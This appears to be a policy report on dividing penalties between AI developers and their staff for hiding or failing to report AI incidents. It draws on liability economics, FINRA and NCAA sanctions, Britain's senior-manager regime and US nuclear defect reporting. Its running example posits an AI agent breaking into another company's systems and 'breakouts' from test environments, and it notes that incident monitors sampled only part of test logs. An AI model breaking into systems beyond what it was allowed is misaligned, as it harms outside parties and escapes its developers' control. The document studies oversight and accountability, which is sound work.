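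Mistakes by courts weaken the case for penalising employees. If courts sometimes punish people who met the standard, careful employees will go well beyond it or avoid the work. In an AI company, they might report every alert or refuse to join the team that runs dangerous tests.

Polinsky and Shavell, writing about accidents, reduce the company's liability by the amount of the employee's fine because the company has already paid for that fine through higher wages. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a company won't raise wages to cover fines for deliberate wrongs that it doesn't want and that employees can avoid committing. An employee's fine for deliberate concealment is therefore no reason to reduce the company's liability.

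### How a strict penalty can stop a firm from looking

A more serious problem with relying on the firm is that a company liable for everything its employees do may be better off not looking for wrongdoing (Arlen 1994, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*).

Monitoring lowers a company's expected penalties by deterring some employees from breaking the law, but raises them by exposing those who break it anyway. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor, and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects to pay one penalty. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the authorities catch half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore leaves the company worse off even though it prevents two offences, and a higher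 penalty widens the gap.

The same problem can affect a search through test logs. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its disclosed cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. These figures don't show that either company was avoiding bad news, since monitoring is expensive and scans miss things. But a company that extended its monitoring to the other 80% would probably find more incidents, and a law that punished each one in the same way would leave the company worse off for having looked. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage monitoring.

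Employees can see that investigating a past incident can't prevent it and may add to the company's liability. They may therefore not believe a company that promises to investigate everything, in which case the promise won't deter them.

### Reduced penalties for firms that monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman propose treating the original wrong and the company's failure to look for it or report it as two separate offences. A company that monitors properly and reports what it finds would pay a much smaller penalty than one that doesn't. The smaller penalty should still be substantial, because a company that paid nothing would have too little reason to prevent incidents or cut back on risky work.

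The larger penalty must be at least the cost of reporting divided by the chance that the authorities will find out anyway. Suppose each offence in the earlier example does $1 million of harm. With good monitoring, half of the offences come to light, so the reduced penalty should be $2 million to make the company pay for the full harm on average. If the authorities have an 80% chance of discovering an offence that the company has found and hidden, the penalty for hiding it must be at least $2.5 million. Persuading the company to monitor in the first place requires a still higher penalty, $3 million plus the cost of the monitoring.

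An all-or-nothing reduction can discourage monitoring. A company that expects to miss one of its duties, perhaps because its employees won't pass on what they see, also expects to lose the whole reduction, so it may stop monitoring too. Where that is likely, Arlen and Kraakman prefer separate reductions for monitoring and for reporting. Halden AI could then get the monitoring reduction for searching its logs well, even if one team hid an incident from it.

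By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states gave companies some form of privilege over their own environmental audits. The states hoped companies would look for violations if the findings could be kept out of court. Arlen and Kraakman object that such a privilege also stops the authorities from using an audit against the employee who broke the law. The doctors in Wei and Heim's review wanted similar protection for incident reports. This makes sense for their honest mistakes, but it would not be worth having if it also covered a manager who had deleted logs.

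### A worked example for the firm

Suppose a company called Halden AI discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's systems. Reporting the incident would cost Halden $5 million in penalties, legal fees, delays and lost customers. If Halden concealed it, there would be a 20% chance of somebody finding out, and Halden would then pay a $1 million fine and lose $10 million more in lawsuits and business. The expected cost of concealment is 0.2 × $11 million, or $2.2 million, so a company that cares only about money would conceal the incident and save an average of $2.8 million.

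A legislature or regulator can reverse this result in three ways.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | 0.2 × $11 million = $2.2 million |
| Chance of discovery rises to 46% | $5 million | 0.46 × $11 million = $5.06 million |
| Fine rises to $16 million | $5 million | 0.2 × $26 million = $5.2 million |
| Halden gets $3 million of cooperation credit for reporting | $2 million | 0.2 × $11 million = $2.2 million |

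The tipping points are a discovery chance of about 45%, a fine of $15 million and a credit of $2.8 million. Arlen and Kraakman's formula gives the same fine. Dividing the $5 million cost of reporting by the 0.2 chance of discovery gives $25 million. Lawsuits and lost business already account for $10 million of that, which leaves $15 million for the fine.

The $1 million fine in this example is the maximum under SB 53, and it adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. The rest of the deterrent comes from customers and private lawsuits. The EU's maximum fine would be a sufficient deterrent if the AI Office imposed it, since a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million.

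Cooperation credit can reduce only the penalty portion of the $5 million that reporting would cost Halden. If Halden would owe a $1 million penalty after reporting and lose the other $4 million in customers and legal fees, reporting would still be more expensive than silence even if the regulator waived the whole penalty. Halden would probably be in this position under SB 53, which penalises failures to report rather than the incidents themselves. A promise to keep some details confidential might reduce Halden's other losses, but the public would learn less.

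Several smaller changes can together make reporting cost less than silence. If the chance of discovery rises to 30%, the fine rises to $5 million and the credit is $1 million, silence costs an expected $4.5 million and reporting costs $4 million. Combining changes is more realistic than making any one of them large enough to be sufficient alone.

The chance of discovery is the least certain number. An incident can come out without the developer's help, as when outside researchers exposed the RubyGems attack four months after it happened, but nobody can count the incidents that never come out. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the deterrent effect of a reporting duty as the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a usable form, multiplied by what enforcement would then cost the company. If either number is close to zero, the duty deters little. A regulator may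 therefore achieve more by checking a sample of logs than by doubling the fine without checking any.

### The employee's own calculation

Suppose Halden's engineer expects to lose $200,000 if she reports, through a missed promotion, forfeited shares and a worse reputation with her managers. If she says nothing, there is a 10% chance that an investigator will later prove she knew. Silence would have a higher expected cost than reporting only if the penalty were above $2 million, because 10% of $2 million is $200,000.

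Some senior researchers could pay a fine large enough to deter them from staying silent about an incident, but most employees could not. A fine larger than a person's wealth deters her no more than one that takes everything she has, and prison would be excessive.

Reducing what she loses by reporting works better. If protection against retaliation cuts her expected loss to $20,000, a penalty just above $200,000 is enough. Time-stamped alerts and receipts might also raise her chance of being caught for not reporting to 50%, and the penalty would then need to exceed only $40,000, which an employer could take from a bonus. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one, even when the expected loss is the same, which is another reason to spend money on records and protection before increasing the fine.

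### If the company pays the employee's fine

A company can undo an employee's penalty by promising to pay it. Halden saves $2.8 million on average by concealing the incident. If the engineer faces a 10% chance of a $2 million fine, promising to cover it costs Halden $200,000 on average. Halden is still $2.6 million better off, and the engineer no longer has a financial reason to report the incident.

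Polinsky and Shavell would let companies indemnify their employees and let employees buy insurance, provided that the company's liability and the employee's together equal the harm. The company and the employee would then jointly bear the full cost of any reduction in care. That is reasonable for accidents, but concealment violates that condition because the company escapes most of the cost whenever nobody finds out.

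Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, allows a company to reimburse an employee's fine only if she acted in good faith. An engineer who knowingly hid an incident should fail that test. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a simpler rule. A firm may not pay a fine that the authority imposes on its employee, and nobody may insure against one. An AI reporting rule could apply the British ban to fines for deliberate concealment. It should still allow the company to pay for an accused employee's lawyer, at least until a tribunal finds against her, or junior employees will be unable to afford a defence. A company could get round the ban by paying the employee a bonus instead, so an auditor would need to check what it paid the people involved.

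### Motives other than money

Many people would report a serious break-in without comparing expected losses, and others would stay silent out of embarrassment or loyalty. Small fines can backfire, as small rewards did in Feldman and Lobel's survey. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. A day-care centre is only loosely comparable to a laboratory, but a low fixed fine for silence might encourage managers to treat the fine as an ordinary business cost.

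Some failures to report have little to do with fear. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. A doctor rarely risks her job by reporting a reaction. She more likely fails to report because the form takes time or because she isn't sure the vaccine caused it. A short form and a clear list of reportable events would probably address these problems better than a penalty would.

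### Blaming junior staff

Cooperation credit gives a company a reason to name somebody, and the easiest person to name is usually junior. In 2015, Volkswagen's American chief executive told Congress that a couple of software engineers were to blame for the company's cheating on emissions tests. US prosecutors later charged the former head of the whole group. A company's first account of who was responsible deserves little weight, whoever turns out to be at fault.

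Polinsky and Shavell note that when a team causes harm, each member may expect to escape blame, and that only a larger penalty could make up for this. For reporting duties, it seems better to make responsibility easier to trace than to raise the penalty, because a larger penalty on whoever gets caught would fall mostly on the people with the weakest evidence in their favour. If internal reports come with receipts, an investigator can find the last person who received a report and did not pass it on.

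The credit a company receives should depend on whether it hands over complete logs, messages and copies of internal reports, which a regulator can check. The company should get no credit for a list of names, because the regulator can't easily check whether it has named the right culprit.

### Harm that no company can pay for

All these calculations assume that the company can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages can't make a company guard properly against harm that would cost more than the company is worth. Once an incident is certain to bankrupt Halden, an extra penalty for hiding it has no effect. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study in which 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. Frontier developers are much richer than most of those organisations, but their worst accidents could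 also cause much more harm.

The nuclear industry has faced this problem too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap is meant to get victims compensated quickly, but it doesn't reduce the danger, and it removes some of the industry's reason to be careful. Regulators have to make up for that with inspections and safety rules.

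For AI companies, the most practical answer is to enforce reporting duties while they are still solvent. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that where insolvency is a concern, the government could inspect a company's monitoring periodically and penalise any weakness before an offence comes to light. A regulator could do the same with near misses. Halden can pay a fine of a few million dollars for hiding a small breakout, and the records might reveal the fault that would otherwise cause a much bigger breakout.

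### A provisional division of liability

The law has to settle who compensates the victims of an incident and who is penalized when nobody reports it. Under the division below, the company compensates the victims whenever the law makes it liable, and the table covers only the additional penalties.

| Conduct | Employee | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error, reported on time | No penalty | Reduced penalty for the incident, if the law imposes one |
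| Negligent silence | A warning or lost bonus, but only if the company trained her | Full penalty for late reporting, with a reduction if its training and monitoring were sound |
| Deliberate concealment | A personal fine that the company may not reimburse, and possibly dismissal | Full penalty for silence, with a large reduction if the company uncovers the concealment and reports it |
| An order to conceal | The heaviest personal penalty for the person who gave the order, and a lighter one for a subordinate who obeyed | The highest penalty, with a reduction only if others in the company expose the order |

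The employee faces no penalty for an *honest error*, so she has no reason to hide it. The company may still have to pay something, since it chose how to run the test and can run it differently.

In cases of *negligent silence*, the employee fails to recognise an event she should have known was reportable, or forgets about it. A small and fairly certain penalty from her employer is enough. A heavy one would be risky, because tribunals will make more mistakes in judging what she ought to have noticed than what she hid. The company bears most of the liability because it can fix the training, the forms and the number of alerts each person must read.

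Deliberate concealment needs a penalty on both the employee and the company. A fine on the company may never reach the employee, and if only the employee is penalized, a company that gains from her silence can compensate her for the risk. The fine has to be much smaller for a company that uncovers the concealment, or the company will do better by not looking. If Halden finds that its engineer deleted the logs and reports this within the deadline, it should pay much less than if it had helped her.

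An order to conceal is worse than one person's silence because it can silence a whole team. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell, 2017) argues that managers are prime targets for incentives to control corporate crime, even when they commit no crime themselves, because they have power over employees. A manager who orders concealment has used that power to hide the incident, and penalizing him may free several subordinates to speak. Those subordinates have less choice, and one who obeys the order but then reports it before investigators ask should face no penalty, since her evidence may be the only way to prove that he gave it.

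The most disputed question will be whether an employee's silence was negligence or deliberate concealment. An engineer who left an alert unopened may have been busy, or may have guessed what was in it. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the tribunal should treat her silence as negligent and leave the larger penalty with the company, because it decided how many alerts she had to read.

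## How self-regulatory bodies divide penalties

FINRA uses separate penalty scales for firms and for the people who work in them. A firm that fails to file a report mostly faces fines, while an individual who hides something mostly faces suspension from the industry. The NCAA fines universities and can also place restrictions on a coach that still apply if he moves to another university.

### FINRA's penalty ranges

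When a FINRA panel finds a violation, it consults FINRA's *Sanction Guidelines* (2022), which give a recommended range of penalties for each common offence. FINRA last revised them in March 2024, without changing the amounts. The table shows the ranges for breaking the duty to report (Rule 4530) and the duty to answer questions (Rule 8210).

| Offence | Small firm | Midsize or large firm | Individual |
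|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | $5,000 to $77,000 | $10,000 to $200,000 | No range |
| No report | $5,000 to $155,000 | $20,000 to $310,000 | No range |
| Late answer | $5,000 to $39,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 | $2,500 to $20,000, and a suspension of three months to two years |
| Incomplete answer | $10,000 to $77,000 | $20,000 to $200,000 | $5,000 to $20,000, and usually a bar |
| No answer, or a false one | $25,000 to $310,000 | $50,000 upwards, with no maximum | $10,000 to $50,000, and a bar as standard for no answer at all |

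FINRA penalises refusing to answer its questions more heavily than failing to report. That makes sense for FINRA, which may hear of a complaint from the customer anyway but can't investigate properly without the firm's records. It suits AI incidents less well, because a regulator that never hears of a break-in won't know to ask about it. An AI rule should therefore penalise failing to report at least as heavily as refusing to answer.

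A panel may set a penalty above these ranges. It may also count each missed report separately or treat a batch with a single cause as one violation.

Rule 4530 has no penalty range for individuals, presumably because the firm does the filing. In the nearest equivalent, a broker who privately settles a customer's complaint faces a fine of up to $20,000 and a suspension of up to two years, or a bar in serious cases. The panel considers whether the broker deceived the firm and whether the settlement prevented a Rule 4530 report. An AI engineer would be doing something similar if she privately apologised to the owner of a server that an AI agent had broken into and asked him not to mention the break-in.

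Fines on individuals are low because the fine is rarely the main penalty. FINRA explains in the Q&A on its *Sanction Guidelines* that it lowered many maximum fines for individuals in 2022 to match past cases, which typically also included a penalty such as suspension. Suspensions normally last at most two years, because FINRA thinks misconduct that deserves more probably deserves a bar. A barred person can seldom return to the industry.

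A self-regulatory body can expel a firm or bar it from one line of business for a set period. The second penalty would work well for an AI company. A regulator could stop Halden AI from running autonomous hacking tests until it repaired its test environment, without affecting the product its customers use.

Panels can also impose one fine jointly on a firm and an employee, so either may end up paying all of it. An AI rule that bans companies from paying employees' fines for deliberate concealment should also ban joint fines for it.

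### What changes the penalty

Panels give great weight to whether a broker admitted the misconduct to her employer, or a firm admitted it to a regulator, before anyone detected it. They also consider whether the broker or firm had repaid customers and corrected procedures by then. A firm can also argue for a lower penalty by showing that its controls and training were reasonable at the time. Penalties are higher for people who hid the misconduct, misled investigators, ignored an earlier warning or had done the same thing before.

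FINRA gives a broker credit less readily for being dismissed than for being fined or suspended by his employer. If he has already served a fine or suspension, a panel should consider giving him some credit for it. To get credit for a dismissal, he must prove that losing the job made him materially less likely to offend again. Lost salary and a long search for work don't count. This approach seems right for AI companies too, since an engineer dismissed for deleting logs may soon find another job.

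FINRA's panels consider a firm's reasonable reliance on competent legal advice as a mitigating factor. For AI incidents, this factor would need tighter wording, because under a vague law almost any company could find a lawyer to advise that an incident wasn't reportable. A company that wants credit for following such advice should have to show the regulator the advice and the facts it gave the lawyer.

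### Spartan Capital and Wedbush

Spartan Capital Securities, a New York brokerage, failed to update Form U4, the registration form a firm files for each broker. The firm must amend the form after events such as a customer winning or settling a claim against the broker. FINRA (2025) found that Spartan knowingly left out claims against its own executives, although FINRA had twice cautioned the firm about them.

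One executive, John Lowry, was a party to 12 awards and settlements totaling more than $1.6 million. He disclosed four late and never disclosed the other eight. Another, Kim Marie Monchik, faced 12 claims that she had failed to supervise brokers. She did not disclose 11 of them and disclosed the twelfth 562 days late.

| | Fine | Recommended range | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spartan | $600,000 | $10,000 to $200,000 for a larger firm, and more in serious cases | An independent consultant to review its procedures, and corrected records |
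| Lowry | $20,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Two-year suspension |
| Monchik | $10,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Two-year suspension |

Lowry's fine is just over 1% of the awards and settlements he should have disclosed, so the suspension is his main penalty. The guidelines allow a bar for someone who meant to conceal information, but FINRA's appeal body chose a suspension, which is one step below a bar. All three appealed to the SEC in November 2024, and the appeals put the penalties on hold.

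An older case, which has been through every appeal, involved Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles brokerage that broke reporting rules 158 times in five and a half years. *Wedbush Securities Inc. and Edward William Wedbush* lists 129 events reported late, 18 reported inaccurately and 11 forms never filed. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Wedbush Securities, Inc* (2012), a panel fined the firm $300,000, or about $1,900 per violation. It fined the founder, Edward Wedbush, $25,000 for failing to supervise the filings and suspended him from most supervisory work for 31 days.

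Wedbush appealed, and FINRA's appeal body doubled his fine and widened the suspension, according to InvestmentNews' *Wedbush founder faces bigger penalty, suspension after losing appeal* (2013). The SEC and a federal appeals court left the tougher penalties in place. Financial Planning's *SEC Wedbush CEO Faces FINRA Suspension After Losing Appeal* notes that he had been the firm's president, chief compliance officer and business conduct manager at the same time.

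FINRA suspended Wedbush for a month for failing to make sure that other people filed reports, but it sought a two-year suspension for Lowry, who hid his own record after his firm had been warned. An AI penalty scale needs roughly as large a gap between the penalties for negligence and concealment.

FINRA has also penalised someone for giving staff poor instructions on what to report. *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) describes a brokerage that dealt mainly in penny stocks and told its employees to report suspicious activity to a colleague named Snow. Its list of warning signs came from a vendor, and Snow testified that the firm had never adapted it to penny stocks. FINRA suspended Snow for six months for this and other failings. An AI company would make the same mistake if it copied a generic list of reportable events, such as the one in this report's model clause, without fitting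 it to its own tests.

### Credit for cooperating with FINRA

FINRA currently gives credit only for "extraordinary" cooperation. A review that FINRA (2026) published in June, by law professor Paul Eckert and former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, recommends dropping that requirement. Eckert and Paredes propose something closer to a sliding scale, with different amounts of credit for different forms of cooperation. They also want FINRA to publish guidance so that firms can tell in advance how much credit each form would earn.

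Eckert and Paredes think a firm that reports its own breach shouldn't automatically be denied credit because Rule 4530 required the report. This is their most debatable proposal, since one can object that nobody deserves a lower penalty for obeying the law and that offering one makes the duty look optional. Some credit still seems worth giving, because without it a firm that doubts FINRA would ever find the breach has little reason to come forward.

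The review also recommends that settlements explain how much credit a firm received and why, so that the next firm's lawyers don't have to guess what credit to expect. FINRA has started a pilot programme to encourage self-reporting, and its chief executive has promised to consider the recommendations but has not committed to adopting them all. Eckert and Paredes say they relied on meetings and their own judgement rather than data, so the review contains no evidence that more generous credit would produce more reports.

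### NCAA levels and exemplary cooperation

The NCAA sorts violations in Division I, its top tier, by seriousness. Level I covers severe breaches, such as those that bring a substantial advantage in recruiting or competition. Level II covers significant breaches with a smaller advantage, and Level III covers isolated or limited ones. For Level I and II violations, a panel weighs aggravating and mitigating factors and classifies the case as aggravated, standard or mitigated, which determines the range of penalties. The panel can classify a university and its coach differently in the same case.

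The NCAA counts "exemplary cooperation" as one of its mitigating factors, and revised the rule on it in 2024. Since cooperation is compulsory, a university has to do more than answer questions to qualify. It might report violations that investigators didn't know about, or spend heavily to collect evidence quickly.

The University of Tennessee benefited from this in 2023. Its football staff had given recruits and players cash and other benefits, and the panel found 18 Level I violations made up of more than 200 breaches. Tennessee had investigated after a tip, dismissed its head coach, Jeremy Pruitt, and helped the NCAA build the case. The panel praised the university's cooperation and did not ban the team from postseason games. It still put the university on probation for five years and fined it more than $8 million. It also restricted Pruitt's work in college sport for six years.

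Tennessee's case looks like the division of liability that Arlen and Kraakman recommend, in which an organisation that exposes misconduct by its own people receives a reduced but still substantial penalty. The case also shows the danger of this approach, because a university in Tennessee's position benefits from blaming a coach it has already dismissed.

### Coaches and show-cause orders

Since January 2023, NCAA rules have held a head coach responsible for violations by anyone who reports to him, directly or indirectly. Before then, he could escape the charge by proving that he had promoted compliance and monitored his staff. That evidence now affects only his penalty. A coach can no longer avoid responsibility by knowing little about what his assistants do, but a careful coach can have a violation on his record because of something his staff hid from him.

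The show-cause order is the NCAA penalty that follows a coach to a new job. While it lasts, any NCAA university that hires him must apply the order's restrictions or persuade the infractions committee that it shouldn't have to. Because the order binds the employer, the NCAA can enforce it without licensing coaches. Few universities want to hire a coach on those terms, so a long order can end his college coaching career.

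The University of Michigan's case, decided in August 2025, produced several such orders. Connor Stalions, a football staff member, had arranged for people to attend future opponents' games and film their coaches' signals. He received an eight-year order. Sherrone Moore, then an assistant coach, deleted a thread of 52 text messages with Stalions when the story broke, but investigators later obtained them. Moore, who was head coach by the time of the decision, received a two-year order and a suspension of three games in all, but could otherwise keep coaching. An engineer thinking of deleting logs might accept such a light penalty for destroying evidence.

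Jim Harbaugh, the head coach during the scheme, received a ten-year order that begins when an earlier four-year order ends in 2028. He had already left to coach a professional team, which NCAA orders don't bind.

In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled show-cause orders void in California because state law protects people's right to practise a lawful profession. The case concerned Todd McNair, a former assistant coach at the University of Southern California, who settled with the NCAA in 2021. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but an AI industry agreement that kept engineers from changing jobs would face the same argument in California, where most frontier developers are based.

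### Penalties that fall on people who did nothing

Investigations in college sport take years, so a ban on postseason games often falls on students who arrived after the violations. By then, the people responsible may have graduated or left for better jobs. In 1987 the NCAA cancelled Southern Methodist University's football season over payments to players, and the team took about two decades to recover.

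Supporters of bans reply that only a competitive penalty worries a rich athletics department, and that students can transfer. But transferring disrupts a student's education, and it's odd to ask that of someone who broke no rule. The NCAA has largely accepted the objection that bans punish the wrong people, and the constitution it adopted in 2022 requires penalties to avoid, as far as possible, punishing athletes who weren't involved.

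The NCAA's infractions panels have since turned from postseason bans to fines. Tennessee's fine was meant to match what the university would have lost by missing two postseasons. The Michigan panel thought the case justified a multi-year ban, but declined to impose one because it would have punished current players for the acts of people who had left. Instead it ordered fines that press reports put at more than $20 million, including the postseason revenue Michigan expected over two seasons. Fines can also hurt people who weren't involved, since a university may cover them by cutting a smaller sport. And a rich department can absorb them more easily than a poor one.

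An AI company's fine likewise falls partly on shareholders and staff who knew nothing. That's easier to defend than penalizing students, who can't choose their coach, because shareholders profit from risky work and can replace the board. Suspending a product is closer to a postseason ban because it hurts customers. It makes sense when the product is dangerous, but not as a punishment for a late report.

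### Whether penalties on individuals work

The best evidence comes from FINRA's register of brokers and financial advisers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow about 1.2 million people who worked in the US industry between 2005 and 2015. They counted settled customer disputes, regulatory and criminal findings, and dismissals after allegations of misconduct.

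About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms the share was above 15%. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. About three-quarters of all offenders were still working as advisers a year later. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Firms that hired past offenders tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff, so advisers dismissed by stricter firms gathered at more tolerant ones.

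These results show that dismissal alone leaves many offenders in the industry. They don't show that penalties fail to deter, because nobody can observe how many advisers behaved well for fear of losing their jobs. They also don't test FINRA's bar. A settled complaint is weak evidence of misconduct, since firms sometimes pay to end a dispute they would have won.

Later research on the same register had broadly similar findings. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) studied brokers who persuaded arbitrators to erase complaints from their public records. Those brokers were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that the erased complaints were useful warnings. Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham (2018) used mergers between firms to show that advisers became more likely to commit misconduct when their new colleagues had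 a history of it. Someone who conceals an incident and then moves to another laboratory may therefore affect how his new team behaves.

Better evidence on deterrence comes from 2012, when responsibility for many medium-sized investment advisory firms passed from the SEC to the states. Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar (2019) found that customer complaints against those firms then rose by 30% to 40% relative to firms that stayed with the SEC. The rules for advisers had hardly changed, so the difference probably came from how closely the firms were supervised, which supports inspecting logs before raising fines.

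Employers' penalties can also be unfair. In a companion paper, Egan, Matvos and Seru found that female advisers were about 20% more likely than male advisers to lose their jobs after misconduct, although the women's misconduct was less costly on average. If an AI company's dismissals decided who carried a damaging record, the record would reproduce that kind of bias.

### A penalty scale for AI incidents

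An incident and the failure to report it should be separate charges, just as FINRA and the NCAA charge a failure to cooperate separately. If Halden hides a break-in that turns out to have been unavoidable, it should owe the full penalty for hiding it but nothing for the break-in itself.

Credit for reporting should shrink with each week of delay, but a badly designed scale can discourage a company that is already late from reporting at all. Suppose a break-in carries a $4 million penalty, which falls by 60% if Halden reports on time. Each week of delay reduces the discount by ten percentage points and adds a late charge of $500,000, with late charges capped at a total of $1.5 million. If Halden never reports, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case it owes the $4 million plus $26 million for concealment.

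| When Halden reports | Penalty for the incident | Penalty for delay or silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $1.6 million | None | $1.6 million |
| Two weeks late | $2.4 million | $1 million | $3.4 million |
| Four weeks late | $3.2 million | $1.5 million | $4.7 million |
| Six weeks late or more | $4 million | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Never | 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million | 0.2 × $26 million = $5.2 million | $6 million on average |

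Halden is always better off reporting today than next week, and reporting late than never. Reporting late is better than silence because the late charge is capped. Without the cap, a report six weeks late would cost $7 million, and a company that had already delayed that long would save money by staying silent. The example leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which would require a larger gap between the penalties for reporting and for silence. SB 53's $1 million maximum is too low for a scale like this.

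A company's discount for reporting its own incident should end as soon as a victim, journalist or regulator asks about it. An employee can likewise receive a small penalty if she reports late but unprompted, and the full penalty if investigators reach her first.

Eckert and Paredes suggest that FINRA should generally have five years to bring a case that doesn't rest on federal securities law, with exceptions. If a similar time limit applied to AI companies, a company could escape the penalty for concealment by hiding an incident for long enough. For concealment, the period should therefore start when the authority learns of the incident.

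The scale also needs a record that remains available when someone changes employers. A brokerage must file Form U5 within 30 days of a broker's departure and state why the broker left, and the next firm can read it. FINRA also keeps jurisdiction over brokers for at least two years after they leave the industry, so resigning doesn't end an investigation. No comparable record exists today for an AI engineer who resigns from Halden.

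A register for AI staff should be much narrower than FINRA's. It should list only people whom an independent tribunal has found to have deliberately hidden an incident or ordered others to hide it, and each entry should expire after a fixed period, perhaps five years. It should exclude employers' allegations, because a company under investigation has a strong incentive to blame someone who has just left. To reduce the legal risk in California, its rules could require a new employer to read the entry and keep that person away from incident reporting and log storage, but still allow the employer to hire them for other work.

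## Holding named executives answerable

A law can name one senior person in advance as answerable for reporting, which is an option between fining the company and punishing the engineer. This *named executive* can't claim that reporting was somebody else's job, and unlike the engineer, she can make the company file a report. A penalty on her also falls on someone who took part in the decision, while a fine falls on shareholders, who may not have. British banking and American nuclear power both use this method, but they differ on whether the executive can be penalized for carelessness or only for knowingly staying silent.

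### British banks

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016. After the financial crisis, bank executives had often escaped penalties because responsibility was spread across committees and nobody could show who was in charge of what.

Under the regime, each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what she is answerable for, and the bank keeps a map of how these statements fit together. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), normally approve her before she starts.

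If the bank then breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can penalise her personally. Under the *reasonable-steps test*, the regulator must prove that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally wanted senior managers to prove their own innocence, but abandoned the idea before anyone used it. A separate conduct rule requires every senior manager to disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about, so an executive can be personally in breach when the bank fails to report something.

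The case closest to an AI company's problems involved Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 because he hadn't made sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier building the system. An AI executive who accepted an outside testing company's word that its test environment was sealed could fall short of the same standard.

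The regime's best-known case involved Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising a senior executive it had just hired. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them, but it failed. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 but kept him as chief executive.

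The regulators treated Staley's conduct as poor judgement rather than dishonesty, which many critics found lenient for a chief executive who had tried to unmask a whistleblower. The FCA later punished him more harshly, banning him from senior roles in finance for approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set his fine at £1.1 million.

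Evidence that the regime improves behaviour is weak. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individuals' conduct, but firms have reason to give their own regulator that answer. The regulators have penalised few senior managers under it. That could mean executives have become more careful, or that they can easily document reasonable steps and regulators struggle to prove those steps weren't taken.

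Britain is now cutting the regime back, mostly for staff below senior management. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announces a target of halving the regime's burden. The largest change is to the certification half, which requires firms to certify every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit for them. Large firms complained of thousands of assessments a year, and several of the 58 respondents to the consultation called the certificate a formality. The government intends to remove the certification requirement from the statute and let the regulators design something lighter. It also plans to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, but those managers would still be personally answerable.

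These changes need an act of Parliament. In the meantime, the regulators have trimmed their own rules, including those on statements of responsibilities, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). Most of these cuts took effect on 24 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes a widespread desire to streamline the regime without undermining its benefits. An AI law could copy Britain's requirements for named executives and statements of responsibilities but leave out the yearly certificates.

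### American nuclear suppliers

The US nuclear rule is older and much narrower, since it covers little besides reporting. It is known as Part 21 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977). It applies to companies that build or run nuclear facilities or supply them with safety-related parts and services. It matters most for suppliers, because power plant operators can usually meet the duty through other reporting rules.

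The duty to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission falls on a *director or responsible officer*, meaning a board member, the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the work. Suppose a supplier finds that a batch of valves departs from the specification:

1. The company has 60 days to work out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the Commission an interim report by day 60.
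2. If the fault could create such a hazard, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing its evaluation.
3. The officer must notify the Commission by fax or telephone within two days, and in writing within 30 days.

The officer can ask a colleague to make the call but remains responsible if nobody makes it. She is excused only if she actually knows that someone has already notified the Commission of the defect in writing.

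An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the Commission faces a civil penalty, unless the Commission's general rules on deliberate misconduct already cover her. Congress set the maximum at $100,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $300,000. Each further day without notice can count as a new violation. Wilful violations can also be crimes. A licensed company can owe a civil penalty for failing to notify even if nobody did so knowingly.

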